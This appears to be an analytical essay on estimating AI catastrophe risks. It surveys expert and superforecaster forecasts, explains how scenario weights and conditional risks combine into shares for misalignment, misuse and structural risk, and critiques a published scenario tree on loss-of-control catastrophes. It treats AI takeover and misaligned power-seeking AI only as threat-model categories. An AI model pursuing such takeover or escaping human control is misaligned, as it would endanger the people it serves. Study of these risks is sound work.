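In a follow-up survey, seven of the superforecasters gave a probability to each of the 16 combinations of four warning signs, with the 16 adding up to 100%, and estimated the risk of extinction in each. The form then showed them the overall risk their answers implied. This is the same procedure as a scenario-based estimate. The overall risk averaged 0.94%, compared with 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, while the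 other five had not changed theirs. The researchers couldn't tell whether the two had responded to recent events or to the exercise of thinking through scenarios.

People can also agree about a scenario's probability and still disagree about its consequences. In the pilot study behind the earlier 20% and 8% forecasts of a threefold acceleration, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute also asked the eight experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median forecasts moved to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, which removed most of their disagreement about speed.

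The two groups still disagreed about harm. METR also asked about four extreme events, including unprecedented changes in global energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap between them did not close. They also interpreted the condition differently, as the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached roughly human-level general ability, while the superforecasters were split on this. Unlike Ruth and Tom, the two groups in this small sample disagreed mainly about conditional risks.

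The most recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a larger survey of AI experts conducted in May and June 2026. The median expert estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
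| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030, not how long it takes to get from human level to superintelligence, so they can't directly replace fast and slow takeoff. The figures don't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by four-fifths, because a world with rapid progress might also differ in competition and regulation.

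The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe on this scale from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of this risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that doesn't involve AI. Others thought dangers unrelated to AI would remain substantial. The experts therefore disagreed partly about how to classify catastrophes with both AI and other causes.

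The survey did not divide AI-related catastrophes into misalignment, misuse and structural risk. A separate Forecasting Research Institute study came closer to estimating the risk from a single source by asking specialists in biosecurity and laboratory biology about human-caused epidemics. Their median estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if language models reached certain capabilities. But a forecaster can't compare this figure with the 2% and 10% above, because the events, conditions and periods are different.

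### Whether anyone can score these forecasts yet

Nobody can yet score these forecasts of AI catastrophe. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true. Metaculus illustrates this with two forecasts about Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its users gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion in value if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market, and a 44% chance if it didn't. If Bing didn't reach 5%, Metaculus would score the 44% forecast and ignore the other.

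This works for ordinary events with short deadlines. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a 14-month tournament with a new conditional question each week, ended in December 2024. The AI questions take much longer. The main questions in McCaslin and colleagues' study start to resolve in 2030, but that will only show which conditions came true. The forecasts of extinction run until 2100, as does Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of ten questions based on the study. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking participants again after 2030 to see whether their estimates have changed as much as they predicted. That would test whether participants understand their own reasoning, but not whether they are right about extinction.

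Even short-term forecasts may take years to score if they depend on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress by 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI may publish the actual figure in 2027, but nobody will know which forecast to score until the end of 2030. The forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 can be scored then too, but if none has happened, that will hardly help to judge them, because a catastrophe is unlikely whether the probability is 0.08% or 1%.

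## Combining scenario weights and conditional risks

Once a forecaster has scenario weights and conditional risks, the rest is arithmetic, but a tempting shortcut can put the wrong source first.

If the scenarios don't overlap and cover every case, each future in which misalignment causes a catastrophe belongs to exactly one of them. The absolute risk from misalignment is therefore the probability of a fast takeoff with such a catastrophe plus the probability of a slow takeoff with one. By the definition of conditional probability, each of these is a scenario weight multiplied by a conditional risk. If w(s) is the weight of scenario s, and p(r | s) is the conditional risk from source r in that scenario, then

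absolute risk from r = Σ w(s) × p(r | s),

where Σ means adding up over all the scenarios. Dividing by the total gives the share:

risk share of r = absolute risk from r / sum of the absolute risks from every source.

A source's share of AI risk depends on the total risk from all sources, so an estimate that covers only one source can't give a share. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) estimated a probability of about 5% that misaligned, power-seeking AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. That figure is an absolute risk that leaves out futures in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so misalignment's share of the total could be 90% or 30%.

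In this invented example, a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a weight of 20% and a slow takeoff 80%, and assigns each catastrophe to one source. The table shows the number of catastrophes in 1,000 possible futures, with the conditional risks in brackets.

| | 200 fast takeoffs | 800 slow takeoffs | All futures | Absolute risk | Risk share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 60 (30%) | 16 (2%) | 76 | 7.6% | 51% |
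| Misuse | 6 (3%) | 24 (3%) | 30 | 3.0% | 20% |
| Structural risk | 4 (2%) | 40 (5%) | 44 | 4.4% | 29% |
| All sources | 70 (35%) | 80 (10%) | 150 | 15% | 100% |

Misalignment is the largest of the three sources of risk overall, even though it is the smallest in a slow takeoff, which the forecaster thinks is four times as likely as a fast one.

### Averaging shares instead of risks

The shortcut is to calculate each source's share of catastrophes within each scenario, then average those shares using the scenario weights. In a fast takeoff, misalignment causes 60 of the 70 catastrophes, or 86%. In a slow takeoff, it causes 16 of 80, or 20%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 86% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 33%.

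| | Share in a fast takeoff | Share in a slow takeoff | Average by scenario weight | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 86% | 20% | 33% | 51% |
| Misuse | 9% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| Structural risk | 6% | 50% | 41% | 29% |

The average ranks structural risk first, although misalignment causes 76 of the 150 catastrophes and structural risk causes only 44. This ranking is wrong because the average doesn't account for how dangerous each scenario is. Slow takeoffs get four-fifths of the weight but produce only slightly more than half of the catastrophes.

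The 33% figure is the share of the risk that the forecaster should expect misalignment to account for within whichever scenario comes true. It differs from misalignment's share of the total probability of catastrophe, which is what people usually mean when they ask how much of the risk is due to misalignment.

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of methods for comparing death rates, describes how Udny Yule in 1934 and Evelyn Kitagawa in the 1960s distinguished a "ratio of averages" from an "average of ratios". The correct risk share is a ratio of averages, because it divides the average risk from one source by the average risk from all sources combined. Yule and Kitagawa pointed out that an average of ratios gives the same answer if it uses different weights. Here, each scenario's weight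 has to be multiplied by the total conditional risk in that scenario, which is the denominator of its ratio.

### Posterior scenario weights

The weights that make the averaged shares come out right are the posterior scenario weights, meaning the probabilities of the scenarios given that a catastrophe has occurred. Of the 150 catastrophes in the example, 70 follow a fast takeoff, so its posterior weight is 70/150, or 47%. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, gives the same result:

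P(fast | catastrophe) = P(fast) × P(catastrophe | fast) / P(catastrophe) = 0.20 × 0.35 / 0.15 = 47%.

The posterior weight of a slow takeoff is 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.15, or 53%. Averaging the shares with these weights gives misalignment 0.47 × 86% + 0.53 × 20%, which is 51% as before. This works for any example, because the total conditional risk cancels out:

posterior weight × share within the scenario
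= [w(s) × p(s) / P] × [p(r | s) / p(s)]
= w(s) × p(r | s) / P.

Here p(s) is the risk from all sources in scenario s, and P is the risk from all sources in all scenarios. Summing the last line over the scenarios gives the original formula for the share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) has a real example with the same structure. About 16.6 million of the 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000 (6%) were 75 or older, but this group accounted for 1.36 million of the 2.4 million deaths that year (57%). Averaging the main causes of death across age groups, with each group weighted by its share of the population, would therefore count the diseases that kill old people far too little.

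Posterior weights are easier to estimate roughly as odds. The prior odds of a fast takeoff are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A fast takeoff is 3.5 times as dangerous as a slow one, so the odds given a catastrophe are 3.5 to 4. Multiplying every conditional risk by the same number would leave the posterior weights unchanged, because the update depends only on the ratio of the risks.

The shortcut gives the right answer if every scenario is equally dangerous, because the posterior weights are then the same as the original ones. It also works if a source has the same share of the risk in every scenario, because the weights then make no difference. Forecasters usually include takeoff speed because they think it affects both the size of the risk and where it comes from, so neither case is likely in an estimate that uses it.

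Averaging shares is also correct if the forecaster estimated posterior weights directly, as in *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a 2023 entry to an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Its authors suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do all economically valuable cognitive work, has contributed to a catastrophe. They then estimate how likely it is that takeoff was fast or slow and how likely it is that humans had lost control. Averaging over their scenarios with these weights attributes 35% of the catastrophes to loss of control, compared with 29% if all the scenarios are treated as equally likely.

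A reader therefore has to check whether a 40% weight on fast takeoff means that a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of happening or that 40% of catastrophes follow one. In the invented example, a forecaster who mistook the posterior weight of 47% for the ordinary weight and multiplied it by the conditional risks would get a total risk of about 22% instead of 15%.

### Adding polarity

The same formula works with four scenarios. The earlier example on polarity also gave a fast takeoff 20%, and put the chance of a unipolar outcome at 70% if takeoff is fast and 15% if it is slow. Suppose the forecaster thinks that one dominant actor makes both an AI takeover and a human seizure of power more likely, while competition between several actors makes structural failures more likely. The conditional risks, again invented, might be:

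| Scenario | Scenario weight | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk | All sources | Posterior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, unipolar | 14% | 33% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 37.1% | 35% |
| Fast, multipolar | 6% | 23% | 1.6% | 5.5% | 30.1% | 12% |
| Slow, unipolar | 12% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 1.6% | 13.4% | 11% |
| Slow, multipolar | 68% | 1.4% | 2.4% | 5.6% | 9.4% | 43% |

(The posterior weights add up to 101% because of rounding.)

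These figures agree with the simpler example. The conditional risk from misalignment in a fast takeoff, for instance, is 0.7 × 33% + 0.3 × 23% = 30%. The absolute risks are therefore still 7.6%, 3.0% and 4.4%, and the shares are unchanged. These averages are also a good test of consistency. If a forecaster's four-scenario figures imply a different risk for a fast takeoff than the one they gave directly, they need to revise one of the two.

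Dividing the scenarios further shows that unipolar worlds account for 45% of the catastrophes despite having a 26% probability. Misalignment causes 77% of the catastrophes in unipolar worlds and 28% of those in multipolar worlds, where structural risk causes about half. Someone confident that no single actor would dominate might therefore rank structural risk first while accepting every number in the table.

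If the forecaster wrongly treated speed and polarity as independent, their estimate of the absolute risk from misalignment would fall from 7.6% to 7.1%. The error is small here because speed affects this risk much more than polarity does. It would be larger for a forecaster who thought misaligned AI was dangerous mainly when a takeoff was both fast and unipolar.

### Counting only existential catastrophes

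The shares also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. An existential catastrophe, such as extinction, permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. To estimate the share of existential risk, the forecaster needs one more number for each source in each scenario, namely the probability that a catastrophe is existential if it happens:

existential risk from r = Σ w(s) × p(r | s) × P(existential | catastrophe from r in s).

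Suppose that in the two-scenario example, half of the catastrophes from misalignment are existential, as are a tenth of those from misuse and a quarter of those from structural risk. Then 1,000 futures contain 38, 3 and 11 existential catastrophes from these sources, respectively. Misalignment causes 51% of all catastrophes but 73% of existential ones, while the share from misuse falls from 20% to 6% and the share from structural risk from 29% to 21%. The absolute risk from each source is lower because only some catastrophes are existential, and the total falls from 15% to 5.2%.

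A forecaster could easily make another averaging mistake when estimating the "half" for misalignment. Perhaps 60% of misalignment catastrophes are existential after a fast takeoff, when people have little time to respond, and only 12.5% after a slow one. Then 36 of the 60 fast cases and 2 of the 16 slow ones are existential, for a total of 38 out of 76, or half. Averaging 60% and 12.5% by scenario weight would give 22%, and the forecaster would expect about 17 existential catastrophes instead of 38.

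The Open Philanthropy contest entry shows how much this choice matters in a published estimate. It assumes that AGI arrives by 2070.

| | Loss of control | Other AGI-related catastrophes | Total | Share from loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% | 49% |
| Recoverable | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% | 23% |
| All | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% | 35% |

Loss of control accounts for about a third of the risk of catastrophe, but about half of the risk of existential catastrophe. The share differs because people would be unable to recover from an estimated 63% of the catastrophes involving loss of control, but only 36% of the others. The lower figure reflects the view that humans who still controlled an AI system would probably have some way to limit the damage.

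Restricting an estimate to existential catastrophes can also add cases. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a sudden disaster, so the probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential | catastrophe) + P(existential without a catastrophe).

If the forecaster in the invented example defined a catastrophe by its death toll, the 52 existential catastrophes would not include this kind of gradual disempowerment. If it happened in another 20 of the 1,000 futures, always because of competitive pressures that no single actor intended, counting those futures would raise the share from structural risk from 21% to 43% (31 of 72) and lower the share from misalignment from 73% to 53%. Whether an estimate includes these futures can therefore matter more than any of its conditional risks.

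Sienicki and Sienicki also warn against judging a policy by the proportion of remaining catastrophes that are existential. If better defences prevented all 27 recoverable misuse catastrophes in the example, that proportion would rise from 35% to 42%. But the absolute risk of an existential catastrophe would stay the same, and the total risk of catastrophe would fall from 15% to 12.3%.

### Weighting by severity

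An estimate can multiply the probability of each outcome by a number for how bad it is, then divide the expected harm, rather than the probability, among the sources of risk. This is a compromise between counting only existential catastrophes, which ignores recoverable disasters even if they kill a billion people, and counting all catastrophes equally, which treats such a disaster as being as bad as extinction.

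For example, extinction would kill ten times as many people as a disaster that killed a tenth of the population. If the forecaster gave every existential catastrophe a severity of 10 and every recoverable one a severity of 1, the expected harm from misalignment would be 38 × 10 + 38 × 1 = 418 units per 1,000 futures. The total from the three sources would be 618 units. Leaving out gradual disempowerment, the shares would be:

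| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All catastrophes count equally | 51% | 20% | 29% |
| Existential catastrophes count 10 times as much | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Only existential catastrophes count | 73% | 6% | 21% |

As the severity of an existential catastrophe rises, the shares move from the top row towards the bottom one but never go outside that range, so a forecaster who is unsure about severity can report both ends. In the contest entry's estimate, loss of control contributes less than everything else to both existential and recoverable catastrophes, so it would come second however much worse the existential ones were. However, its 5.7% is so close to 6.0% that a small revision could reverse the order.

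Rating the severity of extinction requires moral judgements as well as death tolls. Someone who also cares about all the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries could give extinction a severity of thousands or millions. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) leaves "major global catastrophe" largely undefined for this reason, and calls its nature "a thorny moral issue".

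Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, show how strongly such judgements can affect a conclusion. They compare AI futures by human welfare and find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce even a small risk of extinction. If some risk remained, the planner might prefer not to develop AI that could replace all human labour. That preference can reverse if people's well-being at any moment can rise without limit as they get richer, because the possible gains from well-aligned AI may then outweigh the loss from extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make extinction less likely. Their model covers only AI takeover, not accidents or misuse, so it can't give shares by source. But a severity-weighted share would require the same kind of judgement about welfare.

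### When a share and a risk move in opposite directions

*An Error in the Use of Statistics* (1902) criticised medical writers for confusing shares with risks by dividing the deaths from a disease by all deaths instead of by the number of people living. Its main example is a treatise on breast disease by Roger Williams, who claimed that cancer was not a disease of old age. An old person can be more likely to die of cancer than a young one even if cancer causes a smaller share of deaths among the old, because other causes of death may increase faster with age.

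The risk from one source of AI risk can likewise rise while its share of the total falls. Suppose new capabilities in the two-scenario example raise the conditional misuse risk from 3% to 3.5% in both scenarios, and the conditional misalignment risk in a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. The absolute risk from misuse rises from 3.0% to 3.5%, but its share of the total falls from 20% to 18%. A government that set its biosecurity budget according to this share would cut spending even though the risk from misuse had risen.

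A source's share of total risk can also rise even when its absolute risk falls and its share falls within every scenario. Suppose safety work lowers the conditional risk from misalignment to 27% in a fast takeoff and 0.9% in a slow one. Suppose better institutions also lower the other two risks in a slow takeoff, to 1.6% for misuse and 2.5% for structural risk. The share from misalignment then falls from 86% to 84% in a fast takeoff and from 20% to 18% in a slow one. The absolute risk from misalignment falls from 7.6% to 6.1%, but its share of total risk rises from 51% to 59%.

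This is a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the paradox to the mistaken intuition that an overall ratio is the average of the group ratios. In the example, slow takeoffs have become half as dangerous, so fast takeoffs, where misalignment causes most catastrophes, now account for 62% of all catastrophes, up from 47%.

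Shares are still useful when the total is uncertain. Medical researchers call a disease's share of all deaths its proportional mortality. *Proportional Mortality due to Heart Failure and Ischemic Heart Diseases*, a study of Brazil, explains that this can be the better measure where death records are more reliable than population counts. Similarly, a forecaster may have clearer views about which sources would cause a catastrophe than about how likely one is. The contest entry takes its total of 26% from other people's forecasts and uses its own scenarios only to divide that total, so an error in the total would change its absolute risks but not its shares.

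## A published scenario tree, step by step

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives explicit probabilities for both takeoff speed and polarity, and shows how they were combined. Mo Putera and coauthors finished it in May 2023 for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, so the estimate reflects their beliefs a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy wanted new considerations that could affect its views on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it could be, and it received 135 submissions, according to Schukraft (2023).

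They suspected that Open Philanthropy was concentrating too heavily on misaligned, power-seeking AI. To test this, they assumed that an AGI-related catastrophe had happened and divided the possibilities into 16 categories. For each category, they estimated how likely loss of control was to be the cause and whether humanity could recover. This takes 63 probabilities, 15 for the branches of the tree and three for each category.

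### The branches and their probabilities

The tree branches first on competition, then on takeoff speed, polarity and alignment. The authors adapted these variables from Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin's classification of AI takeover stories and added futures with aligned AI so the tree would also cover misuse.

Competition is intense if AI companies or countries spend more than a year trying to "win at all costs", for example if a country devotes over 1% of its GDP to AI research. A world is unipolar if the leading system becomes too powerful to defeat before the second-best system reaches AGI. An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, even if it misunderstands the instructions or isn't competent enough to carry them out.

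In the table, each percentage in brackets assumes the branches to its left.

| Competition | Takeoff | Polarity | Probability of all three | Chance that AI is misaligned | Probability of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intense (60%) | Fast (50%) | Unipolar (60%) | 18% | 70% | 12.6% |
| Intense (60%) | Fast (50%) | Multipolar (40%) | 12% | 80% | 9.6% |
| Intense (60%) | Slow (50%) | Unipolar (30%) | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
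| Intense (60%) | Slow (50%) | Multipolar (70%) | 21% | 65% | 13.7% |
| Mild (40%) | Fast (30%) | Unipolar (75%) | 9% | 65% | 5.9% |
| Mild (40%) | Fast (30%) | Multipolar (25%) | 3% | 70% | 2.1% |
| Mild (40%) | Slow (70%) | Unipolar (50%) | 14% | 50% | 7.0% |
| Mild (40%) | Slow (70%) | Multipolar (50%) | 14% | 55% | 7.7% |

The last column covers the eight categories, or leaves, with misaligned AI. The second row, for example, is 60% × 50% × 40% × 80% = 9.6%. The matching leaf with aligned AI is 60% × 50% × 40% × 20% = 2.4%.

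The rows add up to 42% for a fast takeoff, 50% for a unipolar outcome and about 64% for misaligned AI. The authors' summary gives 40%, 54% and 64% respectively, and they say that their tree favours unipolar scenarios, but it splits evenly between unipolar and multipolar ones.

The authors seem to have averaged the branches without weighting them. The four probabilities of a unipolar outcome are 60%, 30%, 75% and 50%, and their plain average is 54%. That average counts the 75% as much as the other figures, though it applies only to fast takeoffs with mild competition, which make up 12% of the total. The same mistake gives a 40% probability of a fast takeoff instead of 42%. For misaligned AI, the weighted and unweighted averages happen to agree after rounding. The authors say they used the probabilities of the individual leaves in the later steps, so the error shouldn't affect their final results.

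The tree rightly links polarity to speed. The outcome is unipolar 64% of the time after a fast takeoff (27 out of 42) and 40% of the time after a slow one (23 out of 58). The 40% looks high given the paper's own evidence. When an AI model set a record for computing power used, another model overtook it after a median of about seven to nine months. The paper's example of a fast takeoff takes less than a year, so a lead that short would rarely last through a slow takeoff unless the lead grew along the way.

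The 60% estimate for intense competition relies on weaker evidence. The authors pointed to the small gaps between leading language models, how quickly people had adopted ChatGPT, and American restrictions on chip exports to China. They were very uncertain whether companies would try to win at all costs, but thought it more likely than not that countries would, particularly the United States and China.

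### From the leaves to existential risk

The paper's loss-of-control group includes misaligned AI that seeks power, Critch's flash economy, Christiano's stories of gradual failure, and unintended military escalation by automated systems. The other group includes engineered pandemics, nuclear war, lasting totalitarian rule, and the erosion of human values under competitive pressure.

These two groups don't match misalignment and misuse. The paper describes the second group as malicious use or misuse of AI that humans control, but the group includes competition eroding human values, a structural risk that doesn't require anyone to misuse AI. The flash economy also has a strong structural element, yet it falls in the first group. Readers therefore can't use the estimate to compare misuse with structural risk.

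The paper attributes catastrophes with mixed causes to loss of control. Its example is a misaligned, power-seeking AI that damages people's ability to reason about the world, which leads to a full-scale nuclear war. This rule increases the share of catastrophes attributed to loss of control, so it can't explain the paper's finding that most catastrophes have other causes.

The 64% for misaligned AI also includes catastrophes that misalignment didn't cause. Averaged over the leaves, loss of control causes only 35% of catastrophes, so at least 29% must happen in worlds where AI is misaligned but have another cause. For example, two countries might fight a nuclear war while their AI systems have bad goals but remain under control.

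One leaf shows how the remaining steps work. In the leaf with intense competition, a fast takeoff, several powerful systems and misaligned AI, the authors put the chance that loss of control is the cause at 70%, the highest in the tree. They think all four of these conditions make recovery harder, so this leaf also has their highest probabilities that a catastrophe is unrecoverable: 80% for loss of control and 55% for other causes. Its contributions to existential risk are then:

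loss of control: 9.6% × 70% × 80% × 26% = 1.4%

other causes: 9.6% × 30% × 55% × 26% = 0.4%.

The 26% is the paper's estimate of the probability of an AGI-related catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070. This leaf accounts for about a quarter of the existential risk from loss of control.

The leaf at the opposite extreme has mild competition, a slow takeoff, one dominant system and aligned AI. It accounts for 7% of catastrophes, and the authors attribute 99% of those to other causes. They give these a 20% chance of being unrecoverable, because pandemics and nuclear war could be devastating even if AI did exactly as people asked. This is the lowest value they use for other causes. The leaf adds about 0.4% to the existential risk from other causes, but almost nothing to the risk from loss of control.

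Over all 16 leaves, 22% of catastrophes are unrecoverable and due to loss of control, and 23% are unrecoverable and due to other causes. Multiplying these shares by the 26% total risk of catastrophe gives the existential risks from the previous section. Loss of control accounts for 5.7%, out of a 9.1% risk of catastrophe from that cause, and other causes account for 6.0%, out of 16.9%.

The paper concluded that Open Philanthropy should consider broadening its priorities because the two existential risks were about equal. Raising the proportion of loss-of-control catastrophes that are unrecoverable from 63% to 66% would make them equal.

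They also say their main point holds under more pessimistic assumptions, such as a chance of over 95% that a catastrophe is unrecoverable. If 95% of loss-of-control catastrophes were unrecoverable, the existential risk from loss of control would be 8.6%, against 6.0% from other causes. Other causes would still account for 41% of the total, which is too much to ignore, but loss of control would clearly be the larger risk.

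### Where the 26% comes from

The total comes mostly from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, a set of questions about global catastrophes. A user called Tamay started the series in October 2018. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asked whether the population would fall that much within any period of five years or less. Another question was whether an AI failure would be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, and a third was whether an AI catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more.

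In May 2023, Metaculus users gave the first two questions 38% and 46%. The authors multiplied these to get a 17% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. They wanted the probability assuming that AGI arrives by 2070, so they divided by the probability of that happening. For this they used 65%, based on a model of AI timelines by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy:

17% / 65% = 26%.

This division is correct only if every AI catastrophe in the 17% happens in a future with AGI by 2070. Some could come from AI that falls short of AGI, or from AGI that arrives in 2080. If such cases made up a quarter of the 17%, the answer would be about 20%. The paper also interprets Cotra's model as giving a probability of AGI by 2070 above 65%, and dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result. If that probability were 80%, the result would be 21%.

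Other problems could make 26% too low. Someone forecasting an "AI failure" might not have counted terrorists who use an obedient AI system to design a pathogen, especially since the series has separate questions about biotechnology and nuclear war. But AI-assisted pandemics and wars are a large part of the authors' other causes, which also include lasting totalitarian rule, and that could be an existential catastrophe without killing a tenth of the population. The authors may therefore have taken a total for a narrower set of catastrophes and divided it using proportions for a broader set.

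The forecasts themselves have changed a lot since 2023.

| Metaculus question | May 2023 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Will the population fall by at least 10% within five years, by 2100? | 38% | 35% |
| If there is a global catastrophe, will an AI failure be the cause? | 46% | 25% |
| If there is an AI catastrophe, will it reduce the population by at least 95%? | 68% | 30% |

Putting the 2026 figures for the first two questions into the paper's formula gives 35% × 25% / 65%, or about 13%. Both existential risks would then be about 3%. Metaculus users also disagree widely. In August 2025, the site showed a range of 13% to 54% around its forecast of 28% for the second question.

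Even in 2023, the total would have been much lower using another Metaculus average, which gave more weight to users with better track records. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* used this average to put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16% in September 2023, roughly a third of the scenario tree's 17%. Dividing 6.16% by 65% would give a total of 9.5% instead of 26%.

Commenters on that post gave several warnings about relying on such numbers. One noted that different people answer each question, so the forecasts can be inconsistent, which is a problem for anyone who multiplies them. Others discussed whether users might enter a low probability of extinction to gain points, since nobody would be left to deduct points if they were wrong. Someone replied that this was unconvincing because hardly anyone answering today would be alive and still interested in their Metaculus score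 in 2100.

The authors checked their total existential risk of 11.7% against Metaculus by multiplying 17% by the 68% from the third question, which gives 12%. The agreement is a coincidence. The 12% is the probability whether or not AGI arrives by 2070, while the 11.7% assumes that it does. Starting from 26% instead of 17%, the Metaculus figure would be 18%. The tree gives a lower result because only 45% of its catastrophes are unrecoverable. (A fall in population of 95% is not quite the same as an unrecoverable catastrophe either.)

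A fairer comparison is with Open Philanthropy's panellists, who gave probabilities of existential catastrophe from about 5% to about 50%, assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The paper's estimate is within that range, but most other estimates are too.

### What a 42% chance of fast takeoff means here

The authors note that every branch of the tree assumes a catastrophe, so the 42% is the probability that takeoff was fast given that a catastrophe occurred, not the overall probability of a fast takeoff.

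Recovering the ordinary scenario weight requires knowing how much more dangerous a fast takeoff is than a slow one. If a fast takeoff is twice as likely as a slow one to lead to catastrophe, the posterior odds of 42 to 58 correspond to prior odds of 21 to 58, and the scenario weight is 21 / (21 + 58), or about 27%.

| Danger of a fast takeoff compared with a slow one | Scenario weight that matches the tree |
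|---|---|
| The same | 42% |
| 2 times | 27% |
| 3 times | 19% |
| 5 times | 13% |

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20% chance and thinks it is three times as dangerous as a slow one would therefore agree closely with the tree, despite the apparent gap between 20% and 42%. The 64% for misaligned AI needs the same correction. If misaligned AI made a catastrophe three times as likely, the tree would imply only a 37% chance that AI turns out misaligned.

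The authors may not have kept to this reading when they chose their numbers. Restrictions on chip exports are better evidence of how competitive the world will be than of how competitive it was in the futures that ended in catastrophe. Similarly, the authors justify a high chance of a multipolar outcome, given intense competition and a slow takeoff, by saying that we should expect "more possible worlds with multiple superintelligences", which sounds like an argument about all worlds.

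If the authors estimated ordinary weights, they gave the more dangerous scenarios too little influence on the result. If a fast takeoff has an ordinary weight of 42% and is twice as dangerous as a slow one, 59% of catastrophes would follow a fast takeoff. Loss of control would then cause more than 35% of catastrophes, because the authors think it is a more likely cause after a fast takeoff.

### Whether the order of the branches matters

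The paper says that its final estimates don't depend on the order of the variables. This must be true if the 16 leaves keep the same probabilities. The tree could have started with takeoff speed, giving a fast takeoff 42%, and then split each case by whether competition was intense. From the tree's existing probabilities, the chance of intense competition would be 71% after a fast takeoff (30 out of 42) and 52% after a slow one (30 out of 58). Multiplying 42% by 71% gives 30% for a fast takeoff with intense competition, the same as 60% × 50% in the original order.

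The probabilities on the branches have to change, though. If someone moved takeoff speed to the front but kept 60% for intense competition in both cases, they would get 42% × 60%, or about 25%, for the same combination. This would wrongly treat speed and competition as independent.

The claim is more doubtful when applied to people's judgement. Few forecasters would say that competition was intense in exactly 71% of the catastrophes that followed a fast takeoff. They might say 60% or 85%, which would change the leaf probabilities. If the results came from merely rearranging the existing numbers, they were bound to agree. A real test would be to ask new people for the probabilities in a different order and compare the leaves.

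Starting with competition still makes sense, because it is easier to judge how a race between companies would affect the speed of takeoff than to infer the race from that speed.

### Manheim's objections

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, raised four objections in the comments. Two of them concern the recommendations more than the estimate. The recommendations called for Open Philanthropy to look into safeguards against nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely, such as giving leaders more time to decide on a nuclear launch and restricting AI in research that could also help make weapons. Manheim replied that Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team already gave AI considerable attention, and that everyone already agreed on keeping AI away from nuclear systems.

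The authors answered that they had searched the funder's grants database and found nothing on AI and biosecurity. Manheim replied that the relevant grants went to people and groups working on biological risks in general. On nuclear weapons, the authors said they knew little about researchers' views beyond the literature, and Manheim pointed to public statements in the press. If he was right on both points, 6.0% could be an accurate estimate of the existential risk from other causes and still be a poor argument for a new programme.

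Manheim's objection about pandemics directly affects the numbers. The authors think that AI could help attackers release several pathogens at once, including some that target crops, and that attackers would have a large advantage over defenders. Manheim doubted that such a pandemic would require a different kind of defence. Early detection, quarantine, contact tracing and fast vaccine production should still help, and he didn't see how AI that wasn't superhuman could carry out the most frightening attacks people had discussed. The authors disagreed because the risk of highly novel strains seemed more than trivial to them, though they weren't sure how AI would create them.

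The authors' case that a pandemic could be unrecoverable also has a gap. They argue that losing 95% of the population would be enough for civilisation to collapse, since the survivors would have no fossil fuels they could extract without heavy machinery. But they define an unrecoverable collapse as one that leaves no group of humans above the minimum viable population, and 5% of humanity is about 400 million people.

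If better defences meant that only 20% of the catastrophes from other causes were unrecoverable, instead of 36%, the existential risk from those causes would fall from 6.0% to 3.4%. Loss of control would then make up 63% of the total existential risk.

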